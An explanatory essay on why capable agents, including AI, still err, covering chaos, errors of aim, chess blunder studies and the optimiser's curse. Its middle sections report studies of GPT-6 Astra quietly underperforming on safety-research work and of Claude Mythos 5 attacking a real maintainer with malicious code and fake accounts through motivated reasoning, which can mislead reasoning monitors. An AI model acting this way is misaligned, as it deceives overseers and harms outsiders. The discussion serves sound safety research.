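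Heninger (2023) works out the limit for a simplified pinball table, where the ball bounces between three round bumpers. A small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves a bumper, and the gap between the predicted path and the real one widens until the next bounce. If each bumper has a radius of 2 cm and the bumpers are 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

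$$\text{error after } N \text{ bounces} \geq 5^N \times \text{initial error}$$

An error the width of an atom in a ball's starting position, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. By then a ball that should hit the middle of a bumper could miss it completely. Quantum physics prevents anyone from setting the starting position more precisely without making the ball's speed less certain, so no agent can predict the path beyond about 12 bounces.

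Better measurement therefore extends predictions by relatively little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for three or four bounces. An agent that measures a million times more precisely can predict only eight or nine more bounces.

Agents can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, so an observer can expect them to get those statistics right. Suppose it rains on 30% of June days in a certain town. If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of rain for every day next June, anyone with the climate records can foresee the error. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably, so the observer can't use even this check.

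The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would make planning impossible for people too. This is a good objection to the claim that chaos rules out superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos sets an upper limit on some abilities.

The essay's more useful point for predicting errors is that an agent can avoid or control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For example, a double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects a capable AI to produce plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. According to Heninger, professional pinball players already keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it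 with the flippers and aiming it up ramps that return it to them. They can't predict the bounces much better than anyone else, so their skill lowers their error rate mostly by changing which shots they have to make.

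## Is a mistake by our standards also a mistake by the agent's?

A mistake by our standards often isn't one by the agent's. An agent can do exactly what it aims to do and still make what everyone around it regards as a terrible mistake. Greater intelligence should help an agent avoid outcomes that are bad by its own standards, but it helps avoid those that are bad by ours only if the agent's goals depend on what we want. Arbital's definition of efficient action likewise covers only errors by the agent's own preferences.

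An agent makes an error of ability when it falls short of its own standard, as when a translator doesn't know a word. It makes an error of aim when it meets its own standard but not someone else's, as when a translator softens an insult to keep the peace and the client wanted it word for word. A bigger vocabulary would prevent the first error, but the translator would probably still soften the insult, just in better wording.

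Even a program with nothing like motives can make errors of aim. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to plan a weight-loss diet, and the solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. This was correct for the formula he had given it, which didn't rule out drinking that much vinegar, so a faster computer would only have produced the same answer sooner.

### Loosemore's argument

The dispute over whether a superintelligent AI would make such errors centres on a few stories. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus described a computer that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, an AI has the goal of producing whatever a program trained on photographs classifies as a smiling face. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that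 this story makes the AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York, thought the stories contradicted themselves. The argument of Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that nobody can stop must know a great deal, including that its own reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short.
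2. Its programmers tell it that the drip isn't what they meant and that the plan must come from a design error.
3. The AI carries on only if it treats its conclusion as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent AI could know that it is fallible and act as if it were infallible. It would notice the conflict and redesign itself to take more context into account.

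Loosemore concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this kind will never become the monster of the stories. He was more cautious in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version for the online forum LessWrong, where he expected the redesigned AI to be only "(probably) safer".

Loosemore blames the stories on an assumed design, in which the AI stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates which actions score best. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints jointly determine both goals and thoughts, so that one badly worded line can't determine the outcome on its own. He pointed out that nobody had built a general AI of the first kind, while about seven billion minds of the second kind existed, namely people. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because people are usually good at working out what others want, and con artists use that skill against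 them.

### The reply that understanding isn't caring

The writer Rob Bensinger answered earlier statements of this argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He accepts that a superintelligent AI would understand what its makers meant, but argues that it would use that knowledge to pursue whatever goal it already had. Its makers would therefore have to get the goal right before the AI was clever enough to work out what they meant, because afterwards it would have no reason to adopt theirs.

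Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this reply. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis implies that we can't infer that an AI wants what we want just because it is very intelligent. It doesn't show that bad goals are likely, because it is only a claim about what is possible.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answers the contradiction Loosemore alleges by pointing out that an AI could be humble about its reasoning without treating its goal as something that could be mistaken. Suppose its goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a pattern taken from its training data. It may doubt whether the drip will produce that pattern, and evidence can correct it. It may also believe its programmers when they say they meant something else, but that has no bearing on whether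 the drip will produce the pattern, so the AI can carry on without thinking itself infallible.

Loosemore also suggests a safeguard, separate code that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea but insufficient, since an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The question is fair, because a rule that blocked every action until the programmers agreed to it would prevent the rewiring.

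The rule is hard to write. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a wish-granting machine has a regret button and steers away from any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them before they can press it. Because the machine understands nothing, the story shows how a check can fail, but not that an intelligent system would get around one. A reader replying to Loosemore added that the stories are only illustrations, and that ruling out the failure in each one helps little if there are many other ways to fail.

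### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that a superintelligent AI could understand what its makers meant, but they disagree about whether its goal uses the same concepts that improve as it learns.

If an AI's goal is to do what the programmers meant, according to its best current understanding of them, then understanding them better also improves its goal, and Loosemore's optimism is reasonable. But if the goal is defined by a smile detector that finished training years ago, the AI can learn everything about human happiness without changing what the detector accepts. Greater intelligence only makes the AI better at finding things that the detector accepts.

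Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a fake, meaning that it scores higher on the AI's goal than any honest plan but the AI's makers would hate it. An AI that considers 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding a fake. One that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it. If learning also cuts the share of fakes to one in 10 million, the stronger AI's chance falls to about 1%, which is still ten times the weaker AI's. So even with shared concepts, an AI's understanding has to improve fast enough to offset the larger number of plans it considers.

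Today's language models are closer to the design Loosemore preferred than to the one he attacked. Training adjusts one large network, which contains both what the model has learned about people and its tendencies to act, and nobody writes the model's goals as a formula. These models are therefore a reasonable test of whether shared concepts are enough.

### Cleverness and wisdom

One proposal splits intelligence into cleverness, the ability to find a plan that achieves a given result, and wisdom, the ability to work out a plan's consequences and judge whether they are desirable. An AI that gained cleverness without wisdom would become more dangerous, much like a plane whose engines were made far more powerful while its steering stayed the same. A slight tremble at the controls could send such a plane into a spin.

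The split is useful, but wisdom in this sense combines predicting outcomes with judging whether they are desirable, and these abilities needn't improve together. Whether people on a dopamine drip would stop feeding their children is a question of fact, and so is whether they would have objected to the drip. More intelligence should improve both predictions. Judging whether the result is desirable also requires a standard, which the facts alone don't supply. An agent may also judge by the right standard when asked but not act on that judgement.

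### The same work under two labels

To distinguish unwillingness from inability, an experimenter can keep a task's technical content the same and change only its apparent purpose. OpenAI did this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the researchers changed only the code's names, comments and documentation, so that the same job looked like either safety research or research on making AI more capable. They measured how much of the job the model did with a marking scheme it couldn't see.

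GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap. Lack of ability can't easily explain Astra's gap, since the work was the same, but it probably explains most of the misses. Of every 100 items, Astra missed about 90 when they looked like safety research, and it would have missed about 84 of those even if they had looked like capabilities research.

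The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points when it left out those in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI left out every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This suggests that Astra's doubts contributed to the missing work, but doesn't prove it, because the doubts may have come up more often on jobs that Astra would have done badly anyway.

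OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams's simpler explanation that the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids refusing outright. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with this explanation. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. That seems right, because a researcher who doesn't know the model is holding back may wrongly conclude that a method doesn't work.

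The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. In some tests, one of the automatic graders scored quiet underperformance higher than refusing or doing the whole job, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that this caused the behaviour. Evidently, the same training that makes a model more able can also lead it to withhold work.

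Open refusals are easier for a user to deal with than sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases, although two of the models often refused to engage with the research.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. AISI described its inquiry in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The full results are in the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

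The investigators restarted the model from a summary of its work up to the point where it was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. In some runs, the model then continued its task in a simulation that could not harm anyone. In other runs, the investigators asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

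With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

So the facts changed the model's answers without changing its conduct, while an explicit ban mostly worked. This fits Bensinger's reply better than Loosemore's argument, since the model could apply the concept of harm correctly but didn't act on it. Still, "knows, but doesn't care" is too simple a description, because Mythos 5 often stated, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

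Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments of this kind, all of which favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. They call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it because it helps models finish tasks. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so a direct question may work partly by bringing up harm.

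In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not going through with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
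| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 was stopped by obstacles that a more capable model might have overcome. A model's lack of ability can hide a wrong aim until the next version is capable enough to achieve it.

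The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, though Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results. Among Anthropic's models the rate fell sharply after Mythos 5, so greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more of these errors. The real improvement may be smaller than the fall suggests, since the later models more often recognised that their alignment was being tested. Anthropic also investigated similar incidents involving its own models and found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time, which it tentatively attributes to changes in training.

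### Which errors more intelligence should remove

More intelligence should remove many errors about facts and the results of plans, and help an agent find better ways to reach its existing goals. It should also remove mistakes that come from misunderstanding what people want, provided the agent acts on what it understands. If an AI assistant keeps booking the wrong hotel because it misreads requests, a more capable model will probably fix the problem.

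There is no similar reason to expect greater intelligence to remove errors of aim, and it can make them more damaging. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes safety tests on AI agents that control robots, including tests with openly harmful instructions. GPT-6 Astra ended in an unsafe state in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. On the deliberately harmful tasks, it succeeded every time at high effort, and no model refused any of them. Extra reasoning therefore reduced errors as judged by the person giving the harmful instruction, but increased them as judged by anyone near the robot.

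When a model judges an act correctly but doesn't use the judgement, better training or an explicit ban looks more promising than extra intelligence. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may help too, but motivated reasoning can mislead it. In one Anthropic incident, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

A forecaster who can't tell whether an error comes from a system's ability or its aims can use the methods of the two experiments. If supplying a missing fact changes what the system does, the error came at least partly from ignorance, and a more capable system would probably make it less often. If the system has the facts and still does the same thing, or does the same work worse when it is labeled differently, the forecaster should ask what has changed in its training before expecting the next version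 to do better.

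## Why does an agent that improves go on making mistakes?

An agent that improves usually goes on making mistakes because it takes on harder tasks. It makes fewer errors on its old tasks, but its overall error rate also depends on how hard the new ones are, so the rate can rise even while the agent gets better at everything.

The Rasch model shows how large this effect can be. An agent of ability 0 fails 12% of the time on tasks of difficulty −2. If its ability rises to 2, it fails only 2% of the time on those tasks, but 50% of the time on tasks of difficulty 2. Once these harder tasks make up more than about a fifth of its work, it fails more often overall than it did before it improved. If they make up half, its overall error rate is 26%. An agent that always picks tasks two units below its own ability will fail 12% of the time no matter how able it becomes.

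Chess has a similar pattern. Players get an Elo rating, a number calculated from their results, and websites tend to pair players with similar ratings. Someone who improves from 1,200 to 1,800 but always plays equals can expect to score half the available points throughout. At 1,800, they could expect to score about 97% against a player rated 1,200.

### Counting mistakes in chess endings

You can't tell from a chess player's results how many mistakes the player made, because opponents make mistakes too. Mistakes can be counted in endings with up to six pieces, since computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every such position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to find blunders in real games, which they defined as moves that turned a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a forced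 draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make the result worse.

They measured skill by Elo rating and time by the seconds left on the player's clock, in games with three minutes per side. For difficulty they mainly used "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If eight of ten legal moves would turn a win into a draw or a loss, the blunder potential is 0.8, and someone moving at random would blunder 80% of the time. This measure comes from the rules of chess, so it avoids the circularity of estimating difficulty from the same results it is supposed to explain.

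In these endings, the blunder rate fell steadily as ratings rose, and levelled off among the strongest players. But the difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 1,200 blundered less often than players rated 1,800 who faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher.

Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fits the blunder rates:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

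Here β is the blunder potential, and c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula is the Rasch model in another notation, with the natural logarithm of c as the ability and the natural logarithm of β/(1 − β) as the difficulty. The tournament players are 1.9 units more able than the amateurs, but a position with a blunder potential of 0.9 is 2.2 units harder than one with 0.5. So the formula predicts more blunders from the tournament players in the harder position than from the amateurs in the easier one. Some of the 1.9-unit gap probably comes from extra time, because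 tournament players usually get much longer than three minutes.

### Which facts predict a blunder?

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Half the moves in their sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
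| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| All measures of difficulty, ratings and time left | 75% |

The additional measures of difficulty included the number of sound moves and the number of blunders the opponent could make in reply. Once the program had all these measures, also giving it ratings and time did not improve its results.

This result depends partly on how much each factor varied. Blunder potential covered most of the range from 0 to 1, while most of the players were amateurs rated between 1,000 and 2,000. Ratings would probably have been more useful if the sample had included complete beginners and chess programs. They were also more useful when the position stayed the same, predicting blunders with 62% accuracy on their own in 25 very common positions. A forecaster should therefore start with whichever varies more, the tasks or the agents.

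*Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) uses a larger dataset, covering 227 million decisions by experienced online chess players who had a winning move available. The players chose a move that gave up the win about 6% of the time. In comparable positions, players with official titles such as master or grandmaster made mistakes about 0.8 percentage points less often than the others. The two groups' raw error rates differed little when the quickest forced checkmate was less than about 30 moves away, counting both sides' moves. Titled players had a clear advantage only when the quickest checkmate was further away. They also gained more from extra thinking time.

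Anderson and colleagues looked at the most common chess positions and found a few where higher-rated players blundered more often, and others where rating made almost no difference. In their examples of positions where higher-rated players blundered more, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so a blunder couldn't have been a deliberate gamble.

The same-task claim is therefore false for those positions, and no version of the Rasch model can fit them. Perhaps stronger players were following a rule that works in most similar endings, while weaker players didn't know it. Stronger players still tend to do better overall, but not necessarily in any given position.

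### The incompetence gap

Human players might just not be good enough yet. The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, from January 2025, argues that no level of intelligence would put an end to mistakes:

1. An agent learns new skills partly by failing at them.
2. However able the agent becomes, there is always a harder problem.
3. What it has learned carries over only partly to unfamiliar problems.
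4. So if it keeps taking on new problems, it will attempt some that it can't yet solve reliably.

An agent's incompetence gap is the difference between what it attempts and what it can do reliably. A driver who has just passed the test and sets off on an icy mountain road has a large gap.

The idea that learning needs failure has some mathematical support. A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely, compared with about 0.14 bits when the agent fails only 2% of the time. So an agent that learns from its own results has a reason to choose tasks it often fails.

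But agents can also learn from other people's failures. A commenter on the post pointed to schools and books, and suggested that existing records contain enough unused know-how to do many things nobody has tried. The author agreed that knowledge reduces the number of failures needed, but replied that no records can help with something radically new. That seems right, although the failures can still happen in practice sessions, where they do little harm, as when a pianist plays hundreds of wrong notes at home before a concert without mistakes.

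*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) supports the third step. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. The paper applies the same method to Chomp, a game simple enough for a computer to identify the perfect moves. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses.

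On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner and then mirroring the opponent. In the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program found the right move whenever it could win. Mirroring doesn't work on other rectangles. The program chose a correct move 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board, and its opening move was wrong in every game on those two boards.

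The researchers then trained another version with the correct moves as extra guidance. It played all 60 test games on the 10×11 board perfectly, but when they started it from positions reached by random moves, it was right only 83% of the time. Someone who had seen only the 60 games would have had no warning of these errors.

The second step is true, since harder problems always exist, but an agent makes mistakes on them only if it attempts them. An accountant who becomes more skilled and keeps the same clients should make fewer mistakes every year.

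### More options to choose from

An agent that improves may also go on making mistakes even if its tasks get no harder. A more able agent can think of more courses of action and carry out more of them. Picking the best of 1,000 options is harder than picking the best of three, so the agent's typical choice may fall further below the best one available.

The chess evidence gives this argument little support. Salant and Spenkuch found that the number of legal moves had almost no effect on the mistake rate if the proportions of winning, drawing and losing moves stayed the same. But each extra drawing move raised the mistake rate by 0.81 percentage points and each extra losing move raised it by 0.25, while each extra winning move lowered it by 0.28. Moves that turn a win into a draw are probably more tempting than losing moves because they are less obviously bad.

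The number of moves may have mattered so little partly because players rarely compare them all. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024), a later version of the study, found that most players' choices looked more like taking the first move that seemed good enough than comparing every move.

Chess endings are also an unusually forgiving test, because any winning move counts as correct. Often one option is better than all the others. Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's estimate of each value contains a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, this happens:

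| Number of options | True value of the best option | True value of the chosen option | Agent's estimate of the chosen option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |

The argument is right that the shortfall grows, from 0.25 with three options to 0.95 with 1,000, but the value of the chosen option also rises, from 0.60 to 2.29. The agent with more options makes more errors if an error means choosing an option much worse than the best available, but fewer if it means choosing one below a fixed standard, such as a value of 0.5.

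Better judgement also reduces the shortfall. Halving the agent's estimation errors would cut its shortfall with 1,000 options from 0.95 to 0.34. So the shortfall grows as an agent improves only if the number of options increases fast enough to outweigh the gains in accuracy.

### The optimiser's curse

The last column of the table shows a different kind of error. With 1,000 options, the agent expects a value of 4.58 and gets 2.29. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

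For example, a firm is choosing between two projects, each really worth £100,000. Its estimate for each is unbiased and equally likely to be £90,000 or £110,000. The firm picks whichever project has the higher estimate. In three of the four equally likely pairs of estimates, the higher one is £110,000, and in the fourth both are £90,000. The chosen project's estimate therefore averages £105,000, so the firm is disappointed by £5,000 on average. With ten such projects, at least one estimate is almost certain to be £110,000, and the average disappointment is nearly £10,000.

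The firm in this example loses nothing by its choice, since both projects are worth the same. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, which may still be the best one. The firm gets into trouble if it spends the expected extra £5,000 in advance.

The curse can lead to a bad choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The other nine held 45 coins each, but dice rolls had raised or lowered their labels by up to 19. The highest label among the nine was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have picked a box of 45 coins over the box of 50.

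An agent can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with what it would have expected beforehand, giving less weight to unreliable estimates. In the table above, this means halving every estimate, so that 4.58 becomes 2.29, which is right on average. The agent is then no longer predictably disappointed. But halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so the agent picks the same option as before and still falls short of the best one by 0.95.

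The remedy also needs a sensible prior expectation, and several commenters asked where that would come from. One expected the curse to be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the world will always be more complicated than any model of it. A superintelligence's estimates will contain errors, but how serious the curse is depends on how large those errors are compared with the differences between the options.

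In a 2007 correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler consider three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are 1 unit apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.54. If they are 2 units apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.21.

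Halving an agent's estimation errors improves its choices as much as doubling the spacing between the options. The agent then picks the best option more often, as long as it faces the same choices. If it moves on to options half as far apart, it is back to picking the best one 73% of the time.

### Declining, testing and keeping a margin

An agent can avoid many of these mistakes by declining tasks it is likely to fail. Suppose success brings a gain and failure a loss, and declining brings neither. The agent should then accept a task only if

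$$P(\text{success}) > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{loss} + \text{gain}}$$

If the loss equals the gain, the agent should accept any task with a better than even chance of success. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs a chance above 90%, which in the Rasch model means a task at least 2.2 units below its ability. This threshold stays the same as the agent improves, so it can accept harder tasks, but the riskiest ones it accepts still have a 10% chance of failure.

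To follow such a rule, a real agent must first know its chances of success. On familiar tasks it can estimate these from its record, but an agent that has just improved has no record on the tasks it has only now become capable of.

Whether an agent goes on making mistakes also depends on who bears the loss. A builder who keeps the profit from a risky job while the neighbours pay for any damage has a reason to accept jobs that aren't worth the risk overall.

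Often someone else chooses the agent's tasks. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* predicts that AI companies will release products that are extremely useful and also get a lot of things wrong, because people will use them for whatever they seem able to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, with people and organisations mostly keeping control. Both forecasts can be true, since a hospital may spend years testing a system before letting it set drug doses, while its staff use the same system for letters and rotas within a week.

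An agent can also avoid errors by testing in simulation. One commenter on the post thinks mistakes would almost disappear with extreme superintelligence, because the AI could simulate molecules from atoms, cells from molecules, and eventually people and the world. Such a simulation has millions of identical parts that follow the same rules, so it needs far less data than a model that learns each part's behaviour separately. The commenter makes an exception for a still smarter AI, because simulating it would amount to building it.

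Simulation should remove many errors, but small inaccuracies can grow quickly in chaotic systems. The optimiser's curse also applies. If an agent tries 1,000 plans in a simulation and picks the one with the best result, it is likely to pick a plan that does better in the simulation than it would in reality. A small real-world trial of that plan would give a fairer estimate, if the plan can be tried on a small scale.

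The agent can also keep a safety margin. An engineer who isn't sure how much a bridge will carry can design it for twice the expected load. If better calculations later halve the uncertainty, the engineer can keep the same design for a safer bridge, or use less steel for a cheaper one that is about as likely to fail as before. A firm whose rivals bid low for contracts may feel pressure to build the cheaper bridge, unless a regulator or customer insists on the margin.

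### When each error costs more

Even if an agent's error rate falls, the harm from its errors can rise, because people tend to trust more capable agents with more important decisions. Suppose an assistant handles payments of £100 and sends 12% of them to the wrong account, losing an average of £12 per payment. When its error rate falls to 2%, its employer lets it handle payments of £10,000, and the average loss rises to £200.

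The assistant would need an error rate of 0.12% to bring the loss back to £12. Lowering the rate from 2% to 0.12% takes about 2.8 more units of ability in the Rasch model, which is more than the 1.9 units between the online amateurs and the world's strongest tournament players. The employer could get the same protection by requiring a second person to approve large payments, if that person caught 94% of the mistakes.

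The mistakes of a powerful agent may also be harder to undo. A chess player who blunders loses at most a game, but an agent that controls a power grid or designs new viruses may not get a second try. For this reason, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that fallibility would make a superintelligent AI more dangerous. Besides overpowering people deliberately, such an AI could kill them by accident in an advanced physics experiment. The paper also argues that people probably would not recognise the AI's errors in time to step in.

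Some readers took the post to mean the opposite, that an AI which makes mistakes would be easier to stop. One replied that mathematicians' errors, such as the flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. Another pointed out that a dangerous plan might be well within an AI's abilities even if the AI still failed at harder problems.

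The second point is stronger, because a task doesn't stay at the edge of an improving agent's abilities. An agent of ability 2 fails half the time at a task of difficulty 2. It fails at the same task 12% of the time at ability 4, and 2% of the time at ability 6. The post agrees that mistakes would offer little lasting protection, since wiping out humanity would soon become easy for an improving AI.

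A high error rate offers even less protection if an agent can try many times. The same commenter imagined an AI making 100 attempts at once and needing only one to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the AI's error rate is 95%, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 99%. This assumes that the failures don't alert anyone who could stop the remaining attempts.

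## Are more intelligent people less prone to errors of reasoning?

More intelligent people make fewer errors of reasoning on average, but their advantage is substantial for some kinds of error and close to zero for others. It tends to be smallest when a problem contains no sign that the first answer people think of may be wrong. Later research has mostly not supported several well-known studies that seemed to show that intelligence makes some errors more common.

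To test this, psychologists usually measure intelligence with tests of general mental ability or the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They count reasoning errors on a separate set of problems, so any link between higher scores and fewer errors isn't true by definition.

### Biases that test scores did not predict

A bias is a tendency to make errors in the same direction. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many of the best-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability avoided some other biases more often. The table gives examples of biases that were related to cognitive ability and biases that were not.

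| Bias | Example of the error | Related to ability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Framing effect | Accepting an operation that "90% survive" but refusing one that "10% die from" | No |
| Conjunction effect | Thinking someone is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk | No |
| Myside bias | Finding evidence more convincing because it supports one's own opinion | No |
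| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on each colour as often as it comes up | Yes |

Probability matching is an error because it wins less often than always betting on the more likely outcome. If a die has four red faces and two green ones, someone who always bets on red wins 67% of the time. Someone who bets on red two-thirds of the time and on green the rest of the time wins only 56%.

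The result for myside bias has held up. Stanovich (2013) reports that across a wide variety of tasks, the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people tended to give more arguments for their own position than against it, and the strength of this tendency was unrelated to their ability.

Some relationships may exist even though the studies didn't find them. A commenter in the forum thread *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* points out that the students in these studies came mostly from the upper half of SAT takers. This range restriction weakens correlations, as it does in research on hiring. A correlation of 0.30 between ability and avoiding a bias among all SAT takers would fall to about 0.19 within the top half. It would not fall to zero, so range restriction can't explain a correlation of zero.

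Noisy measurement could hide more of the link between intelligence and reasoning errors, because a person's answer to one or two questions depends a lot on luck, which ability tests can't predict. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* collects tasks for 41 heuristics and biases. It also gives figures for how consistently each task measures a person's bias, where researchers have reported them.

### Seeing one version of a question or both

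Many biases appear only as a difference between people's answers to two versions of a question. To measure the framing effect, a researcher can tell one group that 90% of patients survive an operation, tell another group that 10% die, and compare how many in each group accept the operation. Alternatively, the researcher can give the same people both descriptions.

Whether intelligence seems to affect reasoning errors can depend on whether each person sees one version of a problem or both. In BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich explains that framing, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) and several other classic biases are quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version. Someone who sees both can notice that the two descriptions mean the same thing, and more intelligent people should be better at noticing this and answering consistently.

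Everyday life is usually more like the first design. A patient hears one description of the operation and has no second version to compare it with. Intelligence may therefore reduce the effect of the doctor's wording less than it would in an experiment that showed people both versions.

The first design has a statistical drawback, though. It doesn't produce a bias score for each person, so the researcher has to check whether the difference between the two groups is smaller among people with high test scores. If the framing effects in the upper and lower halves of the ability range differ by half the size of the overall effect, detecting that difference takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect. A study that finds no relationship may therefore have missed a modest one, although that is a less convincing explanation when the same result appears for so many different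 biases.

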